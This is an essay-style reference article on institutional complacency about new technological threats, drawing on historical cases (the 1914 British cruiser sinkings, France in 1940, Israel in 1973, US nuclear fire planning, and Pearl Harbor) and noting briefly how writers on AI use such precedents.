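# Historical precedents for institutional complacency about emerging technology risk

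## What institutional complacency is

Institutional complacency is an organisation's continued failure to act on a threat it has been warned about and could reduce, because its leaders wrongly feel safe enough. Historians and sociologists have studied it in armed forces, intelligence services, a space agency, regulators and manufacturers, often where a new technology had created or increased the danger. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite these cases as precedents, meaning past cases used as evidence of what will happen or what people should do in a present one.

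### The cruisers of September 1914

On 22 September 1914, seven weeks after Britain entered the First World War, the German submarine U-9 sank three British armoured cruisers, the Aboukir, the Hogue and the Cressy, off the Dutch coast. The attack killed 1,459 men.

The cruisers were obsolete and crewed mostly by reservists. For weeks they had patrolled the southern North Sea in support of destroyers based at Harwich. The Wartime Memories Project's *HMS Cressy during the Great War* lists Admiral Jellicoe, who commanded the main British fleet, and Commodores Keyes and Tyrwhitt among the senior officers who opposed the arrangement. Sailors called the cruisers the "live bait squadron". Winston Churchill, the minister responsible for the navy as First Lord of the Admiralty, heard the nickname when he visited the fleet on 17 September. The next day he advised in writing that the cruisers "ought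 not to continue on this beat", because nothing they did there justified the risk. By Churchill's account, Prince Louis of Battenberg, the navy's professional head, agreed at once and told the Chief of Staff to move them. But on 19 September, when gales were keeping the destroyers in harbour, the Admiralty ordered the cruisers to watch an area called the Broad Fourteens without them.

A warning protects people only if those in authority receive it, believe it, turn it into a decision and make sure their subordinates carry the decision out. Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, describes a similar process in which people filter out warning signals or do not recognise them, nobody acts, and the problems build up. If Churchill's account is right, those in authority received the warning about the cruisers, believed it and made a decision, but did not make sure it was carried out. More intelligence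 about the enemy would not have helped, because Prince Louis had already approved the ships' withdrawal.

That answer needs qualifying, because the objectors feared a raid by modern German surface ships rather than submarines. In his minute, which World War 1 Naval Combat's *Churchill's Minute Regarding The Cressys* prints in full, Churchill never mentions submarines, and he asks for battle cruisers or battleships at Sheerness as support, which is a remedy for a surface raid. The Naval Staff, in the Admiralty's own history of these months (1924), found that people at the Admiralty had also seen the danger from submarines but had taken no step against it before the ships sank. The same history records a plan to move a battle fleet to Sheerness on 23 September, but its account of the loss mentions no order to withdraw the cruisers, so the claim that such an order existed rests largely on Churchill.

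The squadron itself did not take the threat of submarines seriously. When Rear-Admiral Christian left the patrol on 20 September to take on coal, he signalled that the captains should alter course as they saw fit to guard against submarine attack. But the squadron had spent five or six weeks on patrol without sighting a submarine, and the Naval Staff judged that the squadron had little fear of one. The cruisers were holding a steady course at 9 or 10 knots when U-9 found them. After the first torpedo struck the Aboukir, the other two cruisers stopped or slowed to save her crew, and U-9 torpedoed both.

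### Telling complacency from other kinds of inaction

An organisation that fails to act on a threat is not complacent if it does not know of the threat, has accepted the risk for good reason, or can do nothing about it. After a disaster, though, these cases all look alike.

The test for ignorance is whether a dated record shows that a specific warning reached someone able to act on it. General unease does not count, since almost any organisation will have had someone who worried. In the case of the cruisers, the Admiralty was clearly not ignorant. It had recognised that its forces in the area were exposed after two German cruisers raided the patrol on 18 August, and it had formed a separate squadron, Cruiser Force K, partly to protect them. That squadron then moved north, first to Rosyth and later to Scapa, and the Admiralty forgot why it had created it. The judgement is harder when one office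 holds a warning that never reaches the people in charge. It seems fair to call that complacency only if those people knew that such reports were being lost and left the reporting channels unchanged.

When a risk was accepted, one should ask whether anyone at the time weighed the danger against the gain, and whether anyone reconsidered when conditions changed. According to the Wartime Memories Project, the Admiralty kept the cruisers out because destroyers could not hold the patrol in frequent bad weather and because it had too few modern light cruisers. It also feared that the Germans meant to block the Scheldt, the river approach to Antwerp. Officers also believed that a submarine could hardly attack in such rough seas. This argument was reasonable while the gale lasted, but at 6.55 p.m. on 21 September the Aboukir reported the sea "still rather rough, but going down", and nobody changed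 the cruisers' orders. The destroyers left Harwich at five the next morning, and the Court of Inquiry accepted that the weather had ruled out an earlier start.

An institution that runs a risk is not complacent merely because a more frightened one would have stopped, since stopping can also do harm. The German navy chose the more cautious course after a British submarine sank the old cruiser Hela near Heligoland on 13 September. Admiral von Ingenohl, who commanded the German battle fleet, decided that his squadrons would exercise only in the Baltic, one at a time, for eight to ten days each. The Naval Staff thought that this badly damaged the fleet's readiness at a critical moment in the war.

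Lack of means is the easiest excuse to check, by finding out whether the organisation, or another with similar resources, took the protective step at some other time. Ingenohl's letter after the loss of the Hela lists the precautions then known, which were searches by torpedo boats, high speed, wide spacing between ships, changes of course, darkness and a screen of destroyers. He doubted that even all of them together would make a fleet safe. Destroyers could not accompany the British cruisers in a gale, and the cruisers burned coal very fast above 12 knots. Changing course required few resources. Christian told the inquiry that ships without destroyers did so every 15 or 20 minutes except in very bad weather, but the evidence of other officers suggests that they generally did not. The Admiralty could also have withdrawn the cruisers. After the sinking it sent two of the remaining ones to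 escort convoys to Gibraltar and left the Harwich flotillas without close armoured support for some weeks, although the Naval Staff considered the risk serious.

The last part of the definition, a false feeling of safety, usually leaves the least evidence, but in this case a contemporary recorded it. Two days after the loss, Dudley Pound, a commander in the main fleet who later became First Sea Lord, wrote in his diary that the navy had "almost begun to consider the German submarines as no good". Overall, the cruisers are a mixed case. Until the sea calmed, their exposure to submarines was at least partly an accepted risk. Their steady course on the last morning looks like complacency. The Admiralty's four-day delay after Churchill's minute is harder to classify, and it would be weak evidence of complacency if the Admiralty had not already known of the patrol's weakness for a month.

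### Turner's incubation period

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied the reports of British public inquiries into accidents and disasters over an eleven-year span. He concluded that large disasters rarely come from one mistake, and that they need time and the resources of an organisation. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective article, sets out his sequence. It begins with a normal state in which people share beliefs about hazards and take the precautions that follow from them. During what Turner called the incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, and nobody notices them or reads them correctly. A precipitating event then shows that the beliefs were wrong, the disaster follows, and rescue work begins. Afterwards people revise their beliefs, often through a public inquiry.

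Turner's 1976 article *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* tested the idea on three disasters and looked for common causes. The causes he found included rigid institutional beliefs, neglect of complaints from outsiders, difficulty in handling information, breaches of regulations and a habit of playing down emerging danger. He also identified "decoys", problems that draw attention away from a larger one. The 1914 patrol fits this rather well. The officers who objected to it were reasonably worried about surface raiders, but their worry produced a plan for heavier ships in support when the cruisers also needed protection from submarines.

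The theory helps explain why an institution can be complacent, and not just careless individuals within it. Turner suggested that organisations achieve a minimum of coordination by persuading their decision-makers to neglect the same considerations. Each decision-maker can then see that sensible colleagues are not worried either.

Incubation differs from complacency, however. Turner, as quoted by the blog Leadership Reverie (2022), held that in most disasters "some forewarning is available potentially" and some avoiding action is possible "notionally". Complacency requires an actual warning and a practicable step. Turner also limited incubation to events that people fail to perceive or misperceive. If the only cause was a poor response to a recognised warning, he thought the result was more likely to be an ordinary accident. His account is therefore most useful for warnings that nobody receives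 or believes, and less useful for organisations that believe a warning but do not decide what to do, or decide but do not act.

### Three kinds of threat

The obstacles to acting on a warning depend a good deal on where the threat comes from.

A rival with a new technology, such as the submarine in 1914, hides what the technology can do and chooses when to use it. The institution therefore has to judge the technology from intelligence and early losses. But it has every reason to judge correctly, because its own people will suffer if it is wrong.

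An institution can get better evidence about its own technology than about an enemy's. The engineers who run a reactor or a spacecraft have the best evidence about its faults, and no enemy is hiding it. But acting on that evidence may mean delaying or shrinking the activity the institution exists to carry out, and the people who would have to order the delay are usually the ones who promised the schedule.

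Other hazards build up slowly in society, as lead from petrol did. They harm many people in small amounts, most of them outside the organisation responsible, and the harm shows up in statistics long before anyone can identify a particular victim. Turner's remarks on power matter most for hazards of this kind. He observed that powerful groups can specify which hazards they recognise and which precautions they think necessary, so disputes over a danger are partly about who may define it.

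AI fits more than one of these headings. A government may see it as a rival state's weapon, and an employer may see it as a slow change in the labour market. For a frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google), it is the institution's own technology. A precedent about a hostile navy may therefore help a government understand a foreign AI programme but still be a poor guide to how a company will treat a fault in its own product.

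### The evidence and the main works

Historians of these failures rely on inquiries, archives and memoirs. Inquiries produce testimony and documents that would otherwise stay private, but they work backwards from a known disaster. The American sociologist Charles Perrow, whom *Barry Turner* quotes, pointed out that accident investigators examine only the systems that failed and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not. Turner added that an inquiry turns a confused problem into a well-structured one, and he warned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight. Witnesses also have careers to protect, as Christian did when he testified about changes of course. Archives are less influenced by the outcome, but they hold only what was written down and kept, so they omit doubts that officers voiced only in conversation. The Naval Staff found no document that explained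 why Cruiser Force K's battle cruisers had gone to Scapa, and had to infer from the timing that submarines were the reason.

Memoirs can restore the conversation, but their authors have an interest in how the story is told. Churchill's is the source for the "live bait" remark and for Prince Louis's agreement, both of which put him in a good light. Heaver (2022), in *The Coal Black Sea*, claims that the inquiry concluded in its classified findings that a submarine attack was inevitable, and that Churchill hushed the findings up. The Western Front Association's *The Coal Black Sea*, which announces a talk by Heaver, also accuses Churchill of shifting the blame to the men at sea. Churchill's memoir only partly supports this accusation. He accepted the court's criticism of the Admiralty as just, then wrote at greater length about what the officers afloat should have done. The Churchill Archives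 Centre holds a printed proof of the court's report with the signals and letters the court considered, so historians can check Churchill's and Heaver's accounts against the documents.

Five works have done much to shape the study of such failures:

- Marc Bloch, *Strange Defeat* (written 1940): a French historian and army officer explains the collapse that he had just witnessed.
- Roberta Wohlstetter, *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962): a study of how signs of the Japanese attack disappeared among irrelevant information.
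- Barry Turner, *Man-Made Disasters* (1978): the full statement of the incubation theory.
- Eliot Cohen and John Gooch, *Military Misfortunes* (1990): an analysis of why competent armed forces fail to learn, anticipate and adapt.
- Diane Vaughan, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996): a study of how NASA came to treat a known fault in the space shuttle as normal.

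## Beliefs that rule a threat out: France in 1940 and Israel in 1973

People sometimes dismiss a warning because they have a settled belief that the event it describes cannot happen, or cannot happen in that place. They may still be competent and worry a good deal about the enemy in general.

Historians have traced such beliefs most closely in armed forces, which write theirs down as doctrine, an official view of how the next war will go. Officers decide, often for good reasons, what the enemy can do and will probably do. Planners place troops, reserves and money to suit that forecast, and intelligence officers look for signs of the expected move. Anyone who then questions the forecast is also questioning the plan. When evidence of a different move arrives, analysts can usually find a reading that fits the forecast. An army massing on a frontier, for example, may be on exercise or may fear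 an attack itself. Analysts can explain away any single report, so the error can last for months if nobody is assigned to put the reports together and ask what would prove the forecast wrong.

### Bloch's charge against the French staff

Germany attacked France and the Low Countries on 10 May 1940 and defeated the French in six weeks. The historian Marc Bloch, a reserve officer who ran fuel supplies for the French First Army, wrote his explanation that summer in *L'Étrange Défaite* (*Strange Defeat*). He called the German triumph essentially an intellectual victory and accused France's commanders of failing to think through the war they were fighting.

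Much of his evidence concerns speed. As the First Army fell back, its headquarters moved 20 to 35 kilometres at a time, at most half an hour by car. On 13 May the staff learned that the Germans had broken the line on the river Meuse, to the south. That same day General Maurice Gamelin, the supreme commander, signed an order to go on holding a line in Belgium. The army did not decide to retreat until 15 May. Later in the month the staff set up forward and rear headquarters, and found that the rear one was closer to the fighting.

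Bloch also recorded how officers explained away what they saw. At Landrecies, an officer in charge of a fuel depot met a column of oddly coloured tanks driving away from where he thought the front was. He concluded that the drivers were lost and was about to run after their commander to redirect him when a passer-by warned him that they were Germans. Near the end of the campaign, a lieutenant reported German tanks on the road to the sea, and the first operations officer he met asked whether he was sure they were not French.

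Bloch blamed the officers' training. The war college's cavalry course taught that tanks were passable in defence and had almost no value in attack. Many tactics instructors thought that motorised units would move slowly because they assumed the units would travel only at night. In 1940 the Germans drove by day almost everywhere. Commanders had also spent money and labour on concrete when they could have spent them on tanks and aircraft. Bloch agreed that France was short of both, and said that soldiers were not solely to blame.

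The American military historian Robert Doughty disagreed about the shortage but supported the charge about doctrine. In *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army*, he counted 2,439 German tanks on the western front, excluding command vehicles, and about as many French ones. He blamed the French failure to mass armour against the German thrusts on a misunderstanding of mechanised warfare. His later book *The Seeds of Disaster* (1985) describes the French doctrine of "methodical battle", in which senior commanders controlled every stage and infantry advanced in short steps under heavy artillery fire. Air Force Magazine's *The Fall of France* (2018) also describes tight control from the top. An officer trained this way would expect an attacker to stop at a major river and bring up his guns, which would give the defenders several days to respond.

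Writers on the defeat, including Bloch, also repeat a remark attributed to Marshal Foch, the Allied commander of 1918, that flying was only a sport and of no use to an army. Foch supposedly said it around 1910, when he headed the war college, but the evidence for this is weak. The wording varies from one writer to the next (in a common English version, aircraft are "interesting toys"), those who quote it seldom cite a document from the time, and Bloch was writing some thirty years later. Even if Foch did say it, he went on to command armies that used aircraft in very large numbers in 1918. The remark is therefore poor evidence of what French officers believed in 1940, and Bloch's account of the war college's teaching is a better guide.

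### A plan for one German move

Shuster (2023), in *Trying Not to Lose It*, argues that the decisive mistake was in the Allied plan and came before any fighting. Gamelin expected the main German attack on the open plains of central Belgium. He drew up three versions of his plan, and in all of them the best French and British troops hurried into Belgium to meet it. They differed mainly in how far the troops would go:

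- Plan E, of September 1939, stopped at the river Escaut and kept much of the French Seventh Army in reserve near Reims.
- Plan D, of November, moved the line another 65 to 95 kilometres east, to the river Dyle, and put the whole Seventh Army at its northern end.
- The Breda variant, of March 1940, sent parts of that army some 48 kilometres further, into the Netherlands.

Gamelin had a reason for each extension. He believed that Germany had more divisions than France, and he wanted the 22 Belgian and 10 Dutch divisions on his side. He also feared that Britain would leave the war if Germany took the Channel coast. By May he had the numbers he wanted, with 151 Allied divisions facing 135 German ones, but to get them he had sent his reserve to the far north of the line. The Germans broke through near Sedan, a town on the Meuse about 240 kilometres from the reserve.

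The Ardennes, a region of wooded hills with the Meuse behind it, lay between the troops in Belgium and the Maginot Line, the chain of forts along the German border. Air Force Magazine reports that the French considered the forest "impenetrable" and gave its approaches the lowest priority for defence. The main German attack came through it. In a book review for The New York Review of Books, Tony Judt writes that the breakthrough involved five armoured divisions, which faced one of the weakest armies in the French line, with many elderly reservists and barely trained recruits. The defenders had no strategic reserve behind them.

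The French forecast was right until the winter, since the first German plan put the main effort in Belgium. In January 1940 information about that plan fell into Belgian hands, which made Gamelin more confident than ever in the forecast. But the loss also helped persuade the Germans to change the plan, so the evidence for his belief was also a reason to doubt it. Shuster calls Gamelin's reasoning mirror imaging, meaning that he expected the enemy to do what he would have done himself. Still, Gamelin had some reason to expect the main attack in Belgium. Armée de Terre's *Entraînement armée française pendant l'Entre-deux-guerres* (2019) points out that the Germans took considerable risks by attacking through the Ardennes.

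Shuster's main criticism is that the Allies came to treat a planning assumption as a fact. Gamelin had thought of a German attack through Luxembourg and the Ardennes that would turn south behind the Maginot Line, but nobody raised it at the critical Allied meetings in November 1939. When the attack came, Gamelin asked his subordinate General Georges whether they could do anything except advance into Belgium. Georges agreed that they could not, since no other plan existed.

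Bloch's account of the decision differs from Shuster's. He recalled that operations staffs argued all winter over whether to wait on the Escaut or advance to the Dyle, and he thought General Billotte, who commanded the northern army group, had the most influence on the outcome. Bloch had no access to the archives, whereas Shuster relies on Gamelin's instructions and the minutes of his meetings. But Bloch also reports that on 11 May, the second day of the campaign, General Prioux, whose motorised cavalry was leading the advance, proposed giving up the manoeuvre and defending the Escaut and the frontier instead. Bloch had reason to believe that Billotte then pressed Prioux to soften his report. In any case, he says, Prioux's superiors ignored it.

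### May's reply

The American historian Ernest May reversed Bloch's title and question. In *Strange victory*, May (2000) set out to explain the German success, because the Allies had measurably stronger forces, including tanks, and the leading German generals thought the attack was a gamble at long odds. According to *Strange Victory*, the Publishers Weekly review of the book, he considered the German army of the late 1930s still a set of improvisations. He also rejected the idea that French soldiers lacked the will to fight. BookPage (2000) cites 124,000 French dead in support of this. Shuster puts the dead of all the Allied armies at only about 100,000, but either figure suggests hard fighting.

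May's own explanation starts with overconfidence. French leaders knew that they were ahead in crucial areas and that the Germans knew it too, so they concluded that Germany would not dare to attack them directly. They also wanted to avoid losses like those of the First World War. May read the Maginot Line as a sign of faith that technology could replace manpower, not of despair. Finally, the French, British and Belgian military bureaucracies were slow.

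May's most original argument concerns intelligence. *Ernest May, 'Strange Victory'*, a University of Sydney summary of his book, explains that the French services collected a great deal of intelligence but did not evaluate it. They passed on rumours without judging the source, and reported individual troop movements without relating them to others. Nobody had the task of combining the reports. The services did not want the responsibility, and the general staff would have resented their taking it on. German intelligence officers, by contrast, studied how the French army issued its orders and concluded that it would react slowly.

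The reports were also of poor quality. In October 1939 an intelligence report to the French air force predicted that Hitler's regime would last until the spring and then give way to communism. Between November 1939 and May 1940 the French received repeated warnings of an immediate attack, but most were too hedged to amount to a definite prediction. Ernest May thinks that by the spring the French had many clues pointing to the Ardennes, but no one who could combine them into an estimate of what Germany intended. On his account, the French failed because their intelligence officers and planners had no regular way to ask each other questions.

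After the war, however, veterans of the French services claimed that they had foreseen the attack and that dull generals had ignored their loud warnings. May checked their account against documents written before the defeat. BookPage quotes his conclusion that "little or no evidence dating from the period itself supports this claim". Checking stories against documents from the time is a good standard, and it separates the credible surviving stories from the doubtful ones fairly well.

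The weakest account comes from the veterans' own association. AASSDN's *1939-40 le commandement militaire est informé des plans d'invasion allemands* says that the intelligence services could clearly see that Germany intended to strike from Sedan towards Dunkirk, and that the high command ignored this because it thought tanks could not get through the Ardennes. The association bases this on a book by Colonel Paillole, a veteran of the services and so the kind of source May distrusted.

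General Marty's testimony is more specific but has the same weakness. In *Le désastre de mai 1940*, he says he wrote a study concluding that several German armoured divisions could be on the Meuse at Sedan within 48 hours. He calls it stupid to say that tanks could not cross the Ardennes when nobody was defending the roads. But for the German dispositions he refers readers to a book published in the 1950s by Gauché, the wartime head of French army intelligence, so he was writing years after he knew how the battle had ended. If a dated copy of the study survives, it would be a serious counter-example to May's argument. Without it, there is only Marty's recollection.

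An exercise held in 1938 is better evidence. General Prételat, who was due to command the Second Army in a war, held manoeuvres that year which suggested that the Ardennes sector could not hold out. His forecast of the time the Germans would need was reportedly within three hours of the time they took in 1940, and colleagues accused him of pessimism. The three-hour figure is the least reliable detail, since people could make that comparison only after the defeat. But an army exercise has a date that can be checked and many officers attend it, and in April 1939 Prételat planned improvements to the frontier defences, on which work had hardly begun when war broke out. The exercise is fair evidence that the army had reason to doubt its belief about the terrain, though it could not have shown where Germany meant to attack two years later.

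Georges made the objection that best fits May's standard. When Gamelin extended his plan into the Netherlands, Georges, his senior field commander, complained that this took away his reserves, and warned that the main German attack might come in the centre. Gamelin replied that abandoning the Dutch was out of the question. He had the power to change the plan, and he had the means to act on the warning, because Plan E had kept the Seventh Army in reserve only months earlier. If any decision of 1940 counts as institutional complacency, it is probably this one. Even here Gamelin was weighing a risk against a gain, although ten Dutch divisions were a small gain for committing his only large reserve. At a parliamentary inquiry in 1947 he defended his use of tanks by asking how he could have known where the Germans would attack, but that uncertainty was a strong reason to keep a reserve.

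Judt accepted much of May's argument, including the part on intelligence, but objected to his claim that France could easily have won. May points to a French success against German tanks at Hannut in Belgium on 13 May. Judt answered that the German tanks there were mostly light models from a secondary force, and that even after a better start, the French would have had no reserve and an inefficient chain of command. He also thought May used evidence unevenly, taking the German generals' doubts at face value but treating the French generals' doubts as a way of asking for money.

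May and Judt disagree most sharply about confidence. May thought the French were arrogant, while Judt thought they lacked confidence above all, after twenty years of hearing about their losses and their low birth rate. Shuster's account suggests that both could be right, because an institution can fear an enemy and still feel too safe about one part of the line. Gamelin's anxiety about German numbers and British loyalty drew his troops north, yet he was sure he knew where the attack would come.

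Bloch's wider argument has held up less well than his testimony. In the last part of his book he blamed French society as a whole, including the unions, the middle classes and the universities. The historian John Horne, in the Trinity College Dublin lecture *Marc Bloch and the Strange Defeat*, notes that recent historians see the result of 1940 as closer and more accidental than Bloch did. Horne adds that if Britain had lost, people could have said much the same about British society. Bloch remains an excellent witness to how one army's staff reacted to events that did not fit its training, but he could not know which French weaknesses had caused the defeat.

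### Israel's "concept"

Historians have to piece together the governing French belief from plans and lectures, but Israeli army intelligence had stated its belief explicitly before the war of October 1973. Its officers called it "the concept". It held that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike deep into Israel from the air and, above all, disable the main Israeli airfields, and that Syria would not start a major war without Egypt. Since Egypt did not have the aircraft for such strikes, analysts concluded that neither country would attack soon.

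The concept came from good intelligence. Egyptian leaders had told their Soviet suppliers that they needed long-range aircraft before they could fight. But in October 1972 President Sadat told his commanders that Egypt would go to war with the weapons it had. He gave up on reconquering the Sinai peninsula by force and settled for crossing the Suez Canal and holding a strip of the far bank. He could do this without destroying Israel's airfields, because Soviet anti-aircraft missiles could keep Israeli aircraft away from the crossing. Egypt no longer needed to meet the first condition, but Israeli analysts kept checking whether it had.

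Israeli analysts had plenty of other evidence that autumn. On 13 September Israeli pilots shot down about a dozen Syrian aircraft, so when Syria moved troops forward, analysts could attribute this to fear or a wish for limited revenge. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan told Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syrian forces were in position to attack. Egypt massed troops along the canal and announced an exercise. Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, wrote on 1 and 3 October that the exercise might be cover for war, but his superior did not send the papers on to headquarters. The Soviet Union then began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. On 5 October the research branch of army intelligence listed the Egyptian preparations in detail but judged the probability of war to be low.

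Early on 6 October the Egyptian source Ashraf Marwan warned the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that the attack would come that day. Egypt and Syria struck at around two in the afternoon. Israel had not yet mobilised its reserves, and about 450 soldiers held the forts along the canal. More than 2,500 Israelis died in the war.

Israeli intelligence already knew about the weapons that did much of the early damage. Egyptian infantry had the Sagger, a portable missile that a soldier steered onto a tank by wire, and Egypt and Syria had the SA-6, a mobile anti-aircraft missile. But Israel's armoured forces had won in 1967 by charging ahead with little infantry or artillery, and commanders still expected tanks and aircraft to break up any crossing of the Suez Canal. In the first days Egyptian infantry stopped Israeli tank attacks at the canal, and Israel lost about a hundred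 aircraft over the whole war. Eliot Cohen and John Gooch, in *Military Misfortunes*, class the case as a failure to anticipate. They look beyond the lack of warning to how the army would have fought with one. That seems right, because a few more days' notice would have put more tanks at the canal without giving their crews a way to counter the Sagger.

A commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, gave its first findings in April 1974. It blamed the intelligence failure on three things. The first was persistent adherence to the concept. The second was a promise by General Eli Zeira, the head of army intelligence, that he could give timely warning of a full-scale war. The army had built its mobilisation plans on that promise. The third was that Zeira and his analysts had ample warning material in the last days before the war and misjudged it. The commission recommended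 removing Zeira, several other intelligence officers and the chief of staff, David Elazar. It did not hold Meir or the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, responsible. Many Israelis thought that unjust, and Meir resigned within days.

Later historians have disputed how much the concept explains. In *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), Uri Bar-Joseph places more of the blame on individuals, and most of all on Zeira. He argues that Zeira let his superiors believe that special listening devices in Egypt were operating when he had not switched them on, so the silence reassured them. Zeira rejected the charge. If Bar-Joseph is right, someone else in Zeira's post might well have given the warning despite holding the same doctrine, and several Israeli officers and officials did suspect war. The concept would still be a necessary part of the explanation, but Zeira's character would also explain a good deal.

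The commission also recommended that the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry develop their own research staffs, because army intelligence had held a near monopoly on national estimates. The army set up a small unit to argue against the prevailing estimate.

That unit still existed on 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. In February 2025 the Israeli army published summaries of its own inquiries. The inquiry teams found that commanders had believed for years that Hamas was deterred and did not want a large war, that Iran and its ally Hezbollah were the more pressing threats, and that intelligence would warn them of any major attack. The army had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass assault but judged it unrealistic. This closely resembles 1973, when Israel also relied on a promised warning. But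 the army was investigating itself, and its inquiries did not cover the government's decisions about Gaza.

### Fire damage in American nuclear planning

An organisation can also rule something out by never calculating it. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the sociologist Lynn Eden asked why American war planners spent decades estimating the blast damage from nuclear weapons but not the fire damage. Fire had done enormous damage at Hiroshima, and the physicists Eden relies on argue that for most modern weapons, fire would often destroy a much larger area than blast.

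Eden's explanation starts in the 1930s, when American air officers planned to win wars by hitting particular factories and power stations with high explosive. They hired engineers who could tell them how much blast would wreck a given building. After 1945 the same community studied bomb damage and nuclear tests, and turned the results into tables showing planners how close a weapon had to land to each target. Fire specialists had fewer posts, less money and no tables. Each round of research improved the knowledge of blast, which made it more reasonable to keep relying on it. Eden calls such a shared way of defining and solving a problem an organisational frame. Her account doesn't require anyone to have suppressed anything, and most of the people involved were doing careful work.

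Planners gave a different reason, that fire was too unpredictable to count on because it depends on the weather, what is inside the buildings and what happens to ignite. A planner who must guarantee that a target is destroyed can reasonably ignore extra damage that may not happen. In the 1980s the physicist Harold Brode and his colleagues, working under government contract, set out to show that fire could be predicted about as well as blast. They argued that a nuclear explosion would start so many fires at once over so wide an area that the rising heat would create its own winds and make the day's weather much less important. By the early 1990s military officials had come close to adding fire to their methods, but they then dropped the work.

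Nobody can settle the question by experiment, since the evidence consists of models, small tests and the burned cities of the Second World War. Eden's best argument is that blast also varies with terrain and construction, yet planners made it predictable by funding decades of research, so fire was unpredictable partly because they had studied it so little. This does not prove Brode's figures, but it weakens the planners' defence, because an organisation that declines to study an effect cannot use its own ignorance as evidence that the effect is unknowable. The French and Israeli errors exposed their own countries to attack, whereas leaving out fire led the planners to understate what their weapons would do to other people, an error that no enemy was going to correct.

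## Warnings lost among false alarms and divided offices: Pearl Harbor and 11 September

On 7 December 1941 aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, in Hawaii, and killed about 2,400 people. The American government had been reading Japan's diplomatic cables for more than a year and expected war within days. But its officers had spread their evidence among several offices, and they had already been through alarms that came to nothing. Unlike the Israeli analysts of 1973, they did not share one governing belief.

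### Signals and noise

Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* distinguishes signals, which point to the real danger, from noise, the mass of irrelevant or misleading information around them. She thought Washington had plenty of signals. The CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor* quotes her conclusion that the failure came from "a plethora of irrelevant" information. After an attack, the signals are easy to pick out because the outcome shows which reports mattered. Beforehand, the same reports fit several possible outcomes, and analysts tend to notice the ones that support what they already expect.

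On 24 September 1941, Tokyo asked its consul in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships lay in each. Officers in Washington had a translation by 9 October, but nobody sent it to the commanders in Hawaii. Although the message looks in hindsight like a request for a target plan, Japanese consuls were also reporting on ships in other ports, and some naval officers thought it was meant to shorten the cables.

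Secrecy made this worse. Only a few senior people saw the decoded cables, known as Magic, and only briefly. According to the CIA review, they had no time to study the material critically, and each assumed the others would interpret it the same way.

Wohlstetter's claim that the information existed needs qualifying, as she partly acknowledged. No last-minute American estimate of Japan's targets included Pearl Harbor, and nobody knew the date of the attack. The historian David Kahn argued in 1991 that no intercepted cable had revealed the plan, because Tokyo had not told its diplomats about it. If he is right, the main fault was a lack of intelligence, and better sorting would have helped less than Wohlstetter supposed. The US Navy could read very little of Japan's main naval code at the time, which supports his argument. The files showed that war was close, and a few items showed Japanese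 interest in Hawaii, but they contained no plain warning of the attack.

### Air attack as a known danger

American officers had practised an air raid on Oahu, so they could imagine one without a decoded cable. At dawn on Sunday 7 February 1932, during a joint exercise, Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell launched 150 aircraft from the carriers Saratoga and Lexington, about forty miles offshore in squally weather. His report, *Operations of the BLUE Air Force in Grand Joint Exercise No. 4* (U.S. Navy, 1932), records slight opposition to the raid.

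Popular accounts overstate how closely this raid resembled the one in 1941. American Heritage's *Early Warning* includes anchored ships among the targets, and the Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum says the umpires judged every warship in the harbour sunk. But Yarnell's account lists airfields, anti-aircraft guns and the depots at Schofield Barracks, an inland army base, as targets. Some of his pilots attacked dummy aircraft that the defenders had put out.

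American Heritage also criticises the umpires for concluding that carriers could hardly attack a well-defended Oahu without heavy losses, but the rest of the exercise helps explain why they thought so. On the first morning a submarine damaged the Saratoga, and three days later defending bombers found both carriers. By that evening the umpires had cut Yarnell's force of about 150 aircraft to 52. They had good reason to doubt that carriers could stay near the island, but much less to doubt the success of a first surprise raid, which might be all an enemy wanted.

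On the night of 11 November 1940, a small force of British biplanes from the carrier Illustrious disabled three of Italy's six battleships in the harbour at Taranto. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Raid at Taranto* (2017) lists nets, barrage balloons and hundreds of guns among the defences, and says the Italian admirals had recognised the danger in theory but believed the harbour was secure.

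Admiral Harold Stark, the US Navy's Chief of Naval Operations, wrote on 22 November that the Taranto raid had increased his concern for the fleet in Hawaii, in a letter quoted in the congressional inquiry's report, *Pearl Harbor Attack*. In January 1941 the Secretary of the Navy warned the Secretary of War that Japan might start a war with a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. He ranked bombing as the greatest danger and torpedo aircraft as the next, according to an extract in Time's *U.S. At War*.

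Nets were the obvious precaution against torpedoes. In the U.S. Navy's *Anti-torpedo baffles for protection against torpedo plane attacks, Pearl Harbor* (1941), dated 15 February, Stark advised that aircraft needed at least 75 feet of water to drop torpedoes successfully. Pearl Harbor was 45 feet deep. Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded the naval district, recommended against nets, and Admiral Husband Kimmel, the fleet commander, agreed to do without them until a lighter kind was available. In June Stark's office withdrew the 75-foot assumption because new American and British torpedoes had run well after much shallower dives. It warned that nobody could assume an anchored ship was safe, but still considered an attack in 60 feet or more much more likely. By December the harbour still had no nets, and the Japanese had adapted their torpedoes to the shallow water.

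Taranto was weaker evidence on this point than some later writers suggest. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives Taranto and Pearl Harbor about the same depth, but Stark's office put the British drops mostly in 78 to 90 feet of water, with a few perhaps in 66 to 72. In February, an officer who knew those figures could reasonably doubt that a similar raid would work at Pearl Harbor. After the June letter, he had much less excuse for relying on shallow water as protection.

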